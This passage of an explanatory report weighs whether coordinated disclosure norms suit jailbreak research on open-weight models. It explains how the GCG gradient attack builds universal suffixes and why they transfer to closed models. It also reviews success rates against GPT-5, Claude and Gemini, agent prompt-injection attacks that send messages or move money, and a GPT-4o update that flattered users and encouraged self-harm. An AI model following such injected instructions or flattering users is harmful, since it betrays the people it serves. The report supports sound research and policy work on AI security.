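# Should attack research on open-weight AI models follow coordinated vulnerability disclosure?

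## What are open-weight attack research and coordinated disclosure?

Attack research on AI models is the search for inputs that make a model do what its developer trained it to refuse. Much of this work uses open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Some attacks that researchers develop on these models also work against commercial models whose parameters are private. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) is a custom from software security in which a person who finds a flaw in a program reports it privately to the maker, allows time for a fix, and then publishes. Whether the custom suits attacks on AI models depends on how those models work and what a developer can do after a report. It depends less than one might expect on whether such an attack counts as a "vulnerability".

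### Models and their safeguards

A language model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that its developer adjusts in training and that determine how the model responds. GPT-4o is a closed model because OpenAI kept the weights on servers it controlled, so outsiders could only send the model text and read its replies. OpenAI put the weights of gpt-oss-120b on a public website, which makes it an open-weight model.

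*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-4o with gpt-oss-120b to show why the difference between closed and open-weight models matters. In April 2025, outside evaluators found that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. OpenAI can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month, because existing copies would keep working even if it stopped offering the files. According to estimates cited in the paper, the best open-weight models are only six to twelve months behind the leading closed ones.

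Developers protect models in two ways. They can train the model to refuse harmful requests, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters prefer, or by showing it attacks during training so that it learns to resist them. This protection is part of the weights, so every copy of them includes it. Developers can also add filters, which are separate programs that check the user's request before it reaches the model, or the answer before it reaches the user, and block what looks harmful. No single safeguard is reliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the usual response, "defence-in-depth", in which a developer combines a safety-trained model with filters on both requests and answers and further monitoring.

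Most of that defence disappears when the weights are public. Anyone running an open-weight model can leave out the filters. Trained refusal is harder to remove, but further training can undo it, and Casper and colleagues note that people have already produced thousands of open-weight text models with the safeguards deliberately trained away. Someone who wants harmful help from an open-weight model therefore has little need for a clever prompt. Such prompts matter most against closed models, whose weights the attacker cannot access, so the transfer of attacks between open and closed models is central to the disclosure question.

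### Jailbreaks and the people who look for them

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. Some jailbreaks need no technical skill, such as rewording the request or splitting a forbidden task into steps that each look innocent. Others are computed. In a gradient attack, the researcher uses the model's weights to calculate which changes to the input weaken refusal, which is why this work so often starts on an open-weight model. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests, while an ordinary one may work for only a single question.

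The people who do this work include developers' staff, contractors, university groups, government institutes and hobbyists. Many call it red teaming. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term to a war game the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. The US National Security Agency used red teams in the 1980s to test classified systems, and in 2023 the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what was then the largest red-teaming exercise on AI models.

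The usual argument for attack research is that developers cannot find every serious flaw themselves, particularly once customers use a model in settings that nobody foresaw. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, a study of how people report AI flaws, add that outsiders bring independence and other kinds of expertise. According to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), skilled attackers with ten attempts still got past safeguards about half the time. Majumdar and colleagues object that AI red teaming has narrowed to breaking individual models, when red teaming originally meant questioning the whole system around them. Their objection matters for disclosure because a successful attack on a model in a laboratory does not establish how much harm the same attack would do in a deployed product.

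### One software flaw, from report to advisory

Software security developed its practices over decades, and one case shows most of them. curl is a free program and code library for moving data across the internet, with more than twenty billion installations. In February 2020 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, rewrote the part that connects through a certain type of proxy, an intermediary server, and introduced a mistake. If the connection was slow and the destination's name was extremely long, curl could copy the name into a memory area too small to hold it and overwrite adjacent memory. Attackers can sometimes use such an overflow to take control of a program. Stenberg recounts in *How I made a heap overflow in curl* (2023) that the mistake went unnoticed for 1,315 days.

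Jay Satiro reported the curl flaw privately on 30 September 2023 through HackerOne, a company that runs reporting channels for software makers. Under curl's present policy, a member of the security team acknowledges a report, and the team then investigates it and either accepts it or explains why it was rejected. For a serious flaw, the reporter and the team then prepare a fix in private. Satiro wrote this fix himself, and it makes curl return an error when the hostname is too long. On 3 October the project warned a private mailing list of Linux distributors, who package curl for their own users and needed to have updates ready. On 11 October it released the fix in version 8.4.0 with a public advisory, *SOCKS5 heap buffer overflow* (2023), which lists the affected versions, offers workarounds for people who can't upgrade, and credits Satiro. He received $4,660, at the time the largest bounty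 paid for a curl flaw.

The embargo, the period in which everyone involved was meant to keep quiet, lasted eleven days. A reader commented under Stenberg's article that the distributor Red Hat had let its patch become visible some hours early, and Stenberg replied that the company had apologised. Publishing the advisory also helped, because another researcher, RyotaK, read it and found a further way to exploit the same mistake, which curl then added to the text. The project recognises that secrecy has drawbacks, and now asks people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly from the start and to privately report only high and critical ones.

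These events follow the sequence in *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment. curl could not complete deployment on its own, because a corrected version protects only those who install it. If a flaw affects many vendors, or a vendor does not respond, a coordinator such as CERT/CC, which has coordinated software disclosures since 1988, may pass on the report and manage publication.

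Satiro had two simpler options. He could have published everything on 30 September, but then attackers and maintainers would have learned of the flaw at the same time, with no fixed version to install. He could also have told nobody and left the flaw in place for the next person to find. CERT/CC's *Why Coordinate Vulnerability Disclosures?* presents CVD as a balance between these extremes, and cites earlier Carnegie Mellon research that found neither was best for society. CERT/CC concedes that the balance involves guesswork, because adversaries may discover a flaw whatever the reporter does, and many flaws are never used in an attack. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* also distinguishes coordinated disclosure, where the reporter and vendor negotiate a timetable, from "responsible" disclosure, where the reporter announces one and expects the vendor to keep up.

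### Method, attack text, product finding

People arguing about whether to disclose attacks on AI can easily misunderstand each other, because a researcher may have any of three things to disclose. A general attack method is a procedure for producing inputs that bypass a model's refusals, described in enough detail that others can apply it to models its inventor never tested. A specific attack text is one such input, ready to paste. A product finding is the observation that a particular version of a named model or service failed on a particular date. An academic paper on jailbreaks can easily contain all three.

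They are easier to tell apart in software. The curl project classified its flaw as CWE-122, the entry for this type of memory overflow in a public catalogue of weakness types, and programmers had known about the type for decades. The news was the product finding that versions 7.69.0 to 8.3.0 contained an instance of it. The counterpart of an attack text would have been a web address with an oversized name in it, which any competent reader of the advisory could have written. So the embargo protected the product finding, and little was left to protect once the corrected version was out.

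The main finding of research on attacking AI models may be the attack method itself, which no developer owns. A company can block one attack text without fixing the underlying weakness, so other texts produced by the same method may still get through. When the flaw is in a particular product, researchers know whom to tell. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) cites a 2023 case in which Google researchers got ChatGPT to reproduce parts of its training data. They told OpenAI privately, waited the 90 days customary in software, and then published. The process was much like a software disclosure, but the researchers had only one company to tell.

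### Is a jailbreak a vulnerability?

In software, a confirmed flaw usually gets a number in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), an international catalogue of publicly known security flaws. Approved organisations, many of them vendors, assign the numbers. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August 2026, first define a vulnerability as an exploitable weakness in a product that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability. Roughly, these mean that unauthorised people can't see data, nobody tampers with data or systems, and the service keeps running. The second part of the definition refers to conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". Only a semicolon joins it to the first part, so it is unclear whether a flaw must meet both.

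Suppose a user talks a chatbot into explaining how to commit a crime. Nobody else's data has leaked, the weights are unchanged, and the service is still up, so it is hard to see a vulnerability under the first half of the definition. Whether the jailbreak meets the second half depends on whether a developer's list of forbidden topics is a *security* policy, which the definition leaves open. Under another rule, bypassing "inherently imperfect" detection or mitigation techniques should not normally count as a vulnerability, and refusal training fits that description rather well. There is an exception for techniques that are fundamentally ineffective, and someone with a universal jailbreak might argue that it shows refusal training is one of them.

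Other provisions favour inclusion. Assigners must not base their decision solely on the fact that a product is AI. They should agree with a supplier who says that a vulnerability exists, and if they are still undecided after an honest effort, they should lean towards assigning a number.

In practice, suppliers mostly exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability disclosure policies. OpenAI (2025) assigns CVE numbers for its own products. In its CVE policy, it calls jailbreaks "AI model safety vulnerabilities" but excludes them and directs them to other channels. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025), a survey of company policies, found jailbreaks in scope only 27% of the time, compared with 90% for flaws described in traditional security terms.

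Prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions to a model working on someone else's behalf, has been accepted as a security vulnerability more readily than jailbreaks have. The vulnerability database GCVE lists a flaw in GitLab, a platform for managing software projects, that let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue (a project ticket). Such an attack clearly breaches another user's confidentiality, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker and any harm falls on people outside the system.

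Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee propose replacing "vulnerability" with "flaw", which they define as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope the developer has defined for the model. They prefer this term partly because people expect a statistical system to make some mistakes. A report that a spam filter missed one message is of little use unless it shows an easy, repeatable way past the filter. By that standard, a jailbreak is a flaw only if it works reliably.

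The definition's weakness is its reliance on what the developer has declared. Cattell and colleagues acknowledge that Meta's documentation for Llama 2 was extensive enough to judge reports against, but that the documentation for Mistral's base model, which the company meant others to build on, was too sparse. Under this definition, a developer that promises nothing is accountable for almost nothing, which is a problem for open-weight models because strangers will use them in all sorts of ways. Cattell and colleagues propose an independent panel to hear disputes and a clause that brings widespread uses into scope whether or not the developer planned for them.

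Longpre and colleagues use a definition that depends less on the developer's intentions. They define a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows the violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. This is close to the second half of the CVE definition, with "security" broadened to include safety, and it clearly covers jailbreaks.

Most jailbreaks are better called flaws than vulnerabilities, and the CVE rules, read naturally, exclude them. But the label matters less than the dispute over it suggests, because the CVE Program does not require an embargo or any other particular disclosure policy. A jailbreak may deserve a private report even if it has no CVE number, and an embargo might not help with one that did get a number.

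### The parts of the question

CERT/CC reduces disclosure to how much to release, to whom, and when. For AI models, it helps to ask separately what the recipient can do with a report, because the answer can be assumed less often than it can for software.

A university group might develop a universal jailbreak on an open-weight model and then find that it works on two closed ones. The developers of all three models should certainly hear first, and perhaps so should the firms that host the open-weight model and developers whose models nobody has yet tried. Deciding where to report such flaws is already difficult in practice. Longpre and colleagues report that researchers asked them several times where to send flaws that affected more than one developer, and that the answer was often several places, each with its own form.

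Among the recipients, the closed-model companies can retrain, add a filter or withdraw the model, while the open-weight developer can improve its next release but cannot change copies already released. The group must also decide what to withhold and for how long. Withholding the attack text achieves little if a capable reader can regenerate it from the published method. curl's embargo had a natural end date, the release of version 8.4.0. If refusal training is still imperfect after every repair, a jailbreak embargo has no such date, so somebody has to choose one.

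## How does a gradient attack work, and why might it carry over to a closed model?

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known gradient attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG leaves a harmful request unchanged and adds a short string of text to the end, called a suffix, which usually looks like gibberish to a person. Some of the suffixes that Zou and colleagues built on small open-weight models also worked on ChatGPT, Google's Bard and, occasionally, Anthropic's Claude. The method for finding such suffixes is well understood, but it is still partly unclear why a suffix fitted to one model's weights should work on another model.

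### What the attack minimises

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Multiplying these probabilities along a phrase gives the probability that the model will write that phrase. GCG takes as its target a phrase that agrees to the request and restates it. With *x* for the request, *s* for the suffix and *y* for this agreeing opening, the loss is

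*L*(*s*) = −log *p*(*y* | *x*, *s*)

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model begins its answer with the agreeing opening, given the request and the suffix. A smaller loss means the opening is more likely. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2.3 corresponds to a probability of 10%, and a loss of 13.8 to one in a million.

The attack targets the opening of the reply, not the harmful answer itself, because a harmful request has many possible answers. Any one of them written out in full would be an arbitrary target and would tie the suffix to a single request. People who wrote jailbreaks by hand had already noticed that a model that starts by agreeing tends to continue. The target restates the request because a suffix could otherwise get the model to agree by changing the subject. Even so, an opening that agrees does not guarantee a harmful answer. Ben-Tov, Geva and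 Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, observed GCG suffixes that got a model to agree and then refuse in the next sentence.

### Searching through text

Attacks on image classifiers are easier to compute than attacks on language models, because a pixel's brightness can change very slightly, which lets the attacker follow the slope of the loss in tiny steps. Text doesn't allow such small changes, because each position in the suffix must hold a whole token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token suffixes. Even changing a single token in an existing ten-token suffix leaves 500,000 options, and finding the true loss of each one means running the model again.

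GCG gets round this by treating the choice of token as if it were continuous. It represents each position as a list of numbers, one for each token in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the current token and a 0 for every other. The loss varies smoothly with these numbers, so the attacker can use the model's weights to calculate the gradient, which is how fast the loss would change if each number rose slightly. If the rate is *g*ₐ for the current token and *g*ᵦ for a candidate, replacing the current token with the candidate would change the loss by an estimated *g*ᵦ − *g*ₐ. A single backward calculation through the model produces the rates for every token at every position.

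The estimates are rough because they describe the slope at the current token, while a swap replaces that token with a different one. GCG therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist promising tokens for each position. It samples swaps at random from these shortlists, runs the model to find the true loss of each, keeps the swap with the lowest loss, and repeats the process from the new suffix.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the current suffix has a loss of 2.30 and that the search is about to test three swaps.

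| Swap | Loss estimated from the gradient | True loss | Probability of the agreeing opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.30 | 10% |
| A | 1.10 | 2.60 | 7% |
| B | 1.50 | 1.90 | 15% |
| C | 2.00 | 1.20 | 30% |

Swap A has the best estimate from the gradient, but it actually makes the agreeing opening less likely than before. C has the worst estimate but the lowest true loss, so GCG keeps C. HotFlip, an earlier method, always took the swap with the best estimate and would have chosen A. GCG can still miss a good swap if the swap's estimate is too poor to make the shortlist. The search isn't guaranteed to find the best suffix, but an attacker doesn't need the best one.

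Most of these techniques existed before 2023. AutoPrompt, which GCG closely resembles, also ranked swaps by gradient and then tested them, but only at one position picked in advance. GCG considers all positions at once, which made a surprisingly large difference. When Zou and colleagues tried to make Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, produce exact harmful sentences, GCG succeeded 57% of the time and AutoPrompt 3%.

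### One suffix for many requests and models

The search described so far produces a suffix for one request on one model. To look for a universal suffix, Zou and colleagues add up the losses over several requests, numbered *j*, and several models, numbered *m*:

*L*(*s*) = Σₘ Σⱼ −log *p*ₘ(*y*ⱼ | *x*ⱼ, *s*)

Each request has its own agreeing opening, but every term uses the same suffix *s*, so the sum is small only if that suffix works on nearly every request. An attacker can add gradients from several models in the same way, as long as the models split text into the same tokens. Zou and colleagues got better results by starting with one request and adding another each time the suffix succeeded on all the earlier ones.

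Adding a second model can change which swap the search keeps. If A, B and C have true losses of 2.40, 1.70 and 3.10 on that model, their totals over both models are 5.00, 3.60 and 4.30, and the search keeps B. C was the best swap for the first model, but its advantage did not carry over to the second.

Zou and colleagues built a single suffix from 25 requests on Llama-2-7B-Chat, and it worked on 84% of 100 new requests to the same model. On Vicuna-7B, a less resistant open-weight model, the figure was 98%.

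Some suffixes work on many requests even when the search that produced them used only one. Ben-Tov and colleagues built 1,200 suffixes on Google's small Gemma2-2B model, each for a single request, and tried them on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on between 20% and 60%. The researchers traced the effect to a few formatting tokens between the user's text and the answer, where the model combines information from what it has read. In successful attacks, most of the information reaching these tokens came from the suffix and very little from the harmful request. Blocking the flow from the suffix to these tokens consistently made the attack fail. Suffixes that dominated the tokens more strongly also worked on more requests. This is good evidence about why a suffix works across requests, but it comes from within individual models and doesn't explain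 why a suffix transfers from one model to another.

A suffix can also fit its source models too closely. In a search using four open-weight models, Zou and colleagues saw success on closed models rise during the first half and then decline, while the loss on the source models levelled off. An attacker who monitors only the source models can't tell when success on closed models has started to decline.

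### Why the attacker needs a surrogate

Calculating the gradient means tracing the effect of each input number through every layer of the model, which requires all the weights. Outsiders who see only a closed model's answers can't do this, and often can't measure the loss either. Other attacks work from the answers alone, but they need repeated queries, which the company can log and block.

An attacker with an open-weight surrogate runs the whole search on their own computer, so the closed model's developer may see nothing until the attacker submits the finished suffix. Nobody can withdraw the surrogate afterwards. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a defence against transferred attacks, adds that every new open-weight release gives attackers another model to work on. How much each new release matters depends on what makes a suffix transfer.

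### Surrogates that had imitated the target

Zou and colleagues suggested an explanation that makes their results less surprising. Vicuna's creators had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, which made it a partial copy of the model under attack. Researchers had long known that attacks on image classifiers transfer better between a model and its imitation than between independent models. The success rates fit this explanation. When Zou and colleagues counted a request as broken if any of several suffixes worked, they broke 86.6% of requests on GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, and 2.1% on Claude 2.

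They also built suffixes on Llama models that had been fine-tuned (trained further) on Claude's outputs, and these transferred better on average than suffixes from the other sources they compared. This supports the imitation explanation less than it seems to, because the average covers a range of closed models, while imitating Claude should improve transfer to Claude in particular. Imitation is also probably not the full explanation, since the suffixes worked on 66% of requests to Google's PaLM 2.

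If imitation is the main cause, transfer should rise when makers of open-weight models train on a closed model's answers and fall when they stop, whatever else the models have in common. Zou and colleagues wrote that the real test would be to deliberately imitate other models and see whether attacks on the imitations transferred better. Two years later, another group ran much the same test with open-weight models.

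### Shared representations

A model encodes the text it processes as long lists of numbers called representations. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, argue that jailbreaks transfer between models that represent text in similar ways. They tested 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on 10,329 prompts, made by applying 33 known jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests. To measure how similar two models were, they compared which of 10,000 harmless prompts lay closest to one another in each model's representations.

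Across 380 pairs of models, no highly similar pair showed weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs shared many jailbreaks. "Transfer" here means how well a prompt's strength on one model predicted its success on the other, so two models can score highly even if most attacks fail on both.

The distillation experiment is more persuasive because Angell and colleagues changed the similarity between models and measured the effect. Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. They trained students on their teachers' answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, mixing in the students' own refusals to preserve their ability to refuse. The training data included no teacher responses to harmful requests. With Gemma-2 27B as teacher and Qwen-2.5 14B as student, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, and it rose by comparable amounts in two other pairs. In all three pairs, distillation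 made jailbreaks that were strong on the student more successful on the teacher. GCG suffixes built on the distilled students also transferred better than those built on the original students.

This suggests that imitation may be one way models develop similar representations, and is less likely to be a competing explanation for transfer. It also means that a closed model's exposure can grow without any change to the model. An attacker could train a better surrogate on the model's answers to ordinary questions, without sending a request that a safety filter would flag. The experiment doesn't prove that similar representations cause transfer, because distillation changes much else about the student, and similarity and transfer didn't increase in step during training. The experiment also used only open-weight models as teachers.

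On this account, attacks should transfer more easily as models converge, even if their developers never share weights or outputs. Angell and colleagues cite the "Platonic representation hypothesis", the conjecture that models trained in different ways are approaching a common representation of the world. If it is right, transfer between leading models should increase over time.

Evidence from GCG is less favourable. Wertheizer and colleagues found that similarity strongly predicted GCG transfer within a model family, with a rank correlation of +0.91, but the correlation between families was −0.34. Their similarity measure and attacks both differed from Angell's, so the results don't directly contradict each other. But an open-weight surrogate and a closed target from another company usually belong to different families, where similarity failed to predict transfer. *Assessing Automated Prompt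 Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a similar divide. Suffixes built on a small Qwen model kept roughly 25–36% success on other Qwen models and mostly failed elsewhere.

Wertheizer and colleagues also trained five models to represent harmful prompts differently from another model. The success rate of transferred GCG attacks fell to 1.1% or less on each of the five; on Mistral-7B it had been 36%. The shared-representation account predicts this drop, but the same training also moved the representations towards refusal, which might have blocked the attacks anyway. Training for divergence alone also stopped nearly all the attacks, but at the strength used, it damaged the model's answers to harmless prompts, so it isn't a clean test of the account either.

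Two models can evidently respond alike to the same input while encoding it differently, so "shared" can't mean that they use the same internal numbers. In experiments on image classifiers, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) found that changes to the image often fooled other classifiers, while changes made directly to a classifier's internal representations barely transferred. Angell's measure allows for this difference because it compares which prompts are neighbours in each model, regardless of their positions.

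### The push away from refusal

A more specific account concerns the part of the representation that governs refusal. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, start from earlier work on the "refusal direction", which is the average representation of harmful prompts minus the average for harmless ones. Adding this direction to a model's internal state makes it refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model comply with harmful ones. If *v* is the refusal direction, *a* the representation of a request and *a*′ its representation once the suffix is attached, then

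push = ⟨*a*, *v*⟩ − ⟨*a*′, *v*⟩

where the angle brackets measure how far a representation extends along *v*. A large push means that the suffix has moved the request a long way from refusal.

For each of four open-weight models, Ball and colleagues used GCG to build 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests. The push was a significant predictor of success on all four models. An increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 3.6 on Llama 3.2 and about 35 on Llama 2. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one explained less than 5% of the variation. The researchers then added a reward for push to GCG's loss, which raised success across requests on Llama 3.2 from 1.4% to 2.1% at best. Too large a reward made the suffixes worse.

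Nearly all of this concerns transfer between requests on one model. Ball and colleagues examined transfer between models for only one pair, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. Suffixes from Llama, the harder model to break, often worked on Qwen, and the push again helped to predict which ones would. So few suffixes from Qwen worked on Llama that no factor had a significant effect. Angell's similarity score is the same in both directions, so it can't explain this difference on its own. The strength of the attack might, since a suffix strong enough to break a resistant model may be more than strong enough to break a weaker one.

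If transfer depends on how hard an attack pushes a model away from refusing, convergence between models has no simple effect on it. Two models could represent text in similar ways while one refused much more firmly, and attacks would then transfer mostly from the firmer model to the weaker one. A closed developer could reduce its exposure to these attacks by strengthening refusal, even as open-weight models became more like its own.

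### Descent from a public base

Many companies fine-tune an open-weight model on their own data instead of training one from scratch. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested whether the fine-tuned model inherits the weaknesses of its public base. They fine-tuned eight open-weight chat models on each of five datasets covering general instructions, coding and mathematics. They then ran GCG on the original models and tried the resulting suffixes on the fine-tuned versions. This simulated an attacker who knows which base a company used but has no access to the weights of its fine-tuned model.

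Suffixes built on the public base succeeded on 9% to 40% of requests to the fine-tuned models, depending on the base. GCG applied directly to the fine-tuned models succeeded on 30% to 70%, so an attacker with only the public base had between a third and just over half the success rate of one with the private weights. For comparison, Tan and colleagues tested suffixes built jointly on Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B. These worked on 40% of requests to models fine-tuned from Llama-2-7B, but on only 0.6% of requests to models fine-tuned from the larger Llama-2-13B. The joint suffixes did worse than suffixes from the model's own base in six of the eight cases. The exceptions were Llama-2-7B, which was one of the sources, and DeepSeek-7B, where the difference was small.

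The base model's representations also helped predict which jailbreaks would transfer. For Llama-2-7B, a simple classifier using only these representations predicted with about 75% accuracy whether a jailbreak would work on a fine-tuned version that was not in its training data. Tan and colleagues used such classifiers to design a stronger attack, which often succeeded on more than 60% of requests even when it was developed on a base model the target was not fine-tuned from. Sharing a base model evidently helps an attacker a good deal but isn't necessary.

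If attacks transfer because a model inherits weaknesses from its base, they should work less well the further the model is trained away from that base. Tan and colleagues tested only a narrow range of such changes, since they fine-tuned most of their models lightly. Further training on human preferences lowered the success of their stronger attack by 5 to 13 percentage points, but the models remained vulnerable. A closed model trained from scratch has no public parent, so under this explanation it should be much safer from GCG suffixes built on open-weight models.

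### The same data, trained twice

The explanations lead to the most different predictions for models that companies train separately on much the same public text. These models should share many weaknesses if similar data lead to similar representations and those let attacks transfer, but fewer if models inherit weaknesses through their weights.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this directly in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They trained small, billion-parameter models from scratch on 25 different datasets, with three runs per dataset that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the data. They then safety-trained each of the 75 resulting models in two separate runs, using the same examples in a different order, which produced 150 models. They gave all of these models 3,212 existing jailbreak prompts and compared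 which prompts each model failed to refuse.

The correlation was 0.984 between two models from the same original run, 0.811 between models from separate runs on the same data, and 0.779 between models from separate runs on different data. Sharing a training run raised the correlation about five times as much as sharing data did. This suggests that models inherit weaknesses from a shared run, and it counts against the idea that training on the same text is enough to give two models the same weaknesses.

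Still, 0.779 is a high correlation for models that share neither data nor a training run. It is high partly because nearly all models refuse the plainest harmful requests and comply with the strongest jailbreaks. The prompts that worked best on one model were about 92% as effective on a model trained separately on different data. However, Chang and colleagues tested existing jailbreak prompts, not GCG suffixes, which are fitted much more closely to one model's weights and may well transfer less.

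The results also limit what a researcher can infer from an attack on one model. Two models trained in separate runs on the same data had the same most effective jailbreak template, out of 91, in only 27% of comparisons. Even if two developers used similar data and safety training, a researcher would have to try a particular attack on each model to know whether it affects both.

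## How often do these attacks work on closed models today?

Suffixes that a gradient attack produces on small open-weight models now mostly fail against the leading closed models. Other attacks developed on open-weight models still transfer to closed models, and a few kinds work on most of the closed models researchers have tried. Published success rates range from 0% to more than 90%. Much of that range comes from differences in what the attack had to achieve and how researchers counted successes.

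### The 2023 results and a replication

Zou and colleagues tried their suffixes on 388 harmful requests. One suffix, built using two sizes each of the open-weight models Vicuna and Guanaco, worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5, 36% to PaLM 2, 29% to GPT-4 and 2% to Claude 2. The higher rates mentioned earlier for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 come from trying four suffixes in turn and counting a success if any of them worked. By that measure, the rate for GPT-4 was 47%.

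Some of these figures overstate the attack's effect. Without any attack, GPT-4 complied with 8% of the requests, and it complied with 13% when the researchers simply asked it to start by agreeing. For PaLM 2, they sampled eight answers to each prompt and counted a success if any one was harmful. The GPT-3.5 result is harder to discount, since that model complied with only 2% of the requests without an attack. But Vicuna's training on ChatGPT's answers probably made GPT-3.5 an unusually easy target.

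Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, built new suffixes on three of the same combinations of source models and tested them on 13 open-weight models. Zou and colleagues had scored replies by searching for set phrases. Meade and colleagues considered this brittle and instead used Llama-Guard, a model trained to recognise harmful text. They also changed the scoring by subtracting the success rate without the suffix, to isolate what the suffix added.

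The suffixes transferred unevenly between models. On average they had no effect on Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B or one version of Starling-7B, all of which had been trained on preferences between answers. They worked better on models fine-tuned only on examples of good answers, though not on all of them. Building suffixes on a resistant model didn't help either. Of three built jointly on two sizes of Llama 2, two drew no harmful answers even from those source models.

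Meade and colleagues reproduced the high rate for GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They drew few conclusions because OpenAI might have blocked such suffixes in the meantime, and outsiders couldn't tell what filters or hidden instructions surrounded the models. Their main claim is that GCG doesn't *reliably* produce suffixes that work across most models, though they accept that such suffixes may exist. Unreliable transfer may still be enough for an attacker, who can build dozens of suffixes and needs only one that works.

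### Text attacks on newer models

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, from June 2026, contains a careful test of GCG transfer, using prompt injection instead of jailbreaks. The targets were agents, models that can read a user's email or bank records and act on what they find. The researchers planted a malicious instruction in material the agent would read and used GCG to surround it with 30 optimised tokens. A program then checked whether the agent had carried out the instruction, such as by sending a message or moving money, so nobody had to interpret the agent's reply to decide whether the attack had worked.

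The researchers built these attacks on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, and kept only those that worked on it at least some of the time. On that model, attacks tailored to one task succeeded in 61% of attempts, and attacks meant for many tasks in 48%. Both kinds still worked fairly often on larger Qwen models, but they worked less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the tailored attacks worked 1.9% of the time, but the many-task attacks worked 7.7% of the time, which would be useful to someone who can send thousands of emails.

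The gradient contributed little in this setting. When the researchers proposed token swaps at random on Qwen3-4B, the attack succeeded in about 33% of attempts on two groups of tasks, compared with about 25% for standard GCG. They also tried TAP, in which one model writes an injection and revises it after seeing how the target responds. TAP succeeded in 4.7% of attempts when aimed directly at GPT-5, so an attacker with ordinary access to GPT-5 did better by querying it than by transferring a suffix from an open-weight model. However, OpenAI can log those queries.

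Ordinary jailbreaks show a similar drop from one generation of models to the next. In *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2026), transferred GCG suffixes, one of several attacks tested, worked on 31.3% of requests to GPT-4.1 and on none to GPT-5. GPT-4.1 complied with 16.3% of the same requests when asked directly, so the suffixes roughly doubled the rate.

The comparison also included a new method by Lian and colleagues, which reached 46.7% on GPT-4.1 and 18.7% on GPT-5, where every older method scored zero. GCG pushes a model towards one exact opening, while the new method accepts any opening with the same meaning and keeps the added text readable, which should make the attack less specific to the model it came from. On GPT-5, adding one token at each step of the search gave only 1.7%, but adding two, four or eight gave between 16% and 19%, so the higher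 rate doesn't depend on choosing one particular number.

*ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) reports a still higher rate. Its program writes an invented conversation that leads up to a harmful request and sends it to a model. A second model scores the answer from 0 to 5 for harm, and the program uses the scores to write better conversations. On OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the program reached a score of 4, which means a nearly complete harmful answer, for 90% of 50 harmful requests.

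Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues then sent the 40 strongest conversations, unchanged, to five closed models. Thirty-six worked on GPT-4o-mini, 28 each on GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, 7 on Claude Opus 4.7 and 6 on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did as badly as GPT-5, which suggests that OpenAI also having made gpt-oss-120b doesn't explain GPT-5's result. The differences between companies are large enough to matter, but 40 attacks are too few to rank the two Claude models.

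No transferred GCG suffix worked on GPT-5 in one comparison, but 70% of the attacks worked in another. The two comparisons used different kinds of attacks, and Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues tried only their best ones. Lian and colleagues also accessed GPT-5 through Microsoft's Azure service, which adds its own filter. None of the text attacks that had substantial success against GPT-5 used gradients, so a disclosure rule that covered only gradient attacks would miss them.

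### Code scanners and images

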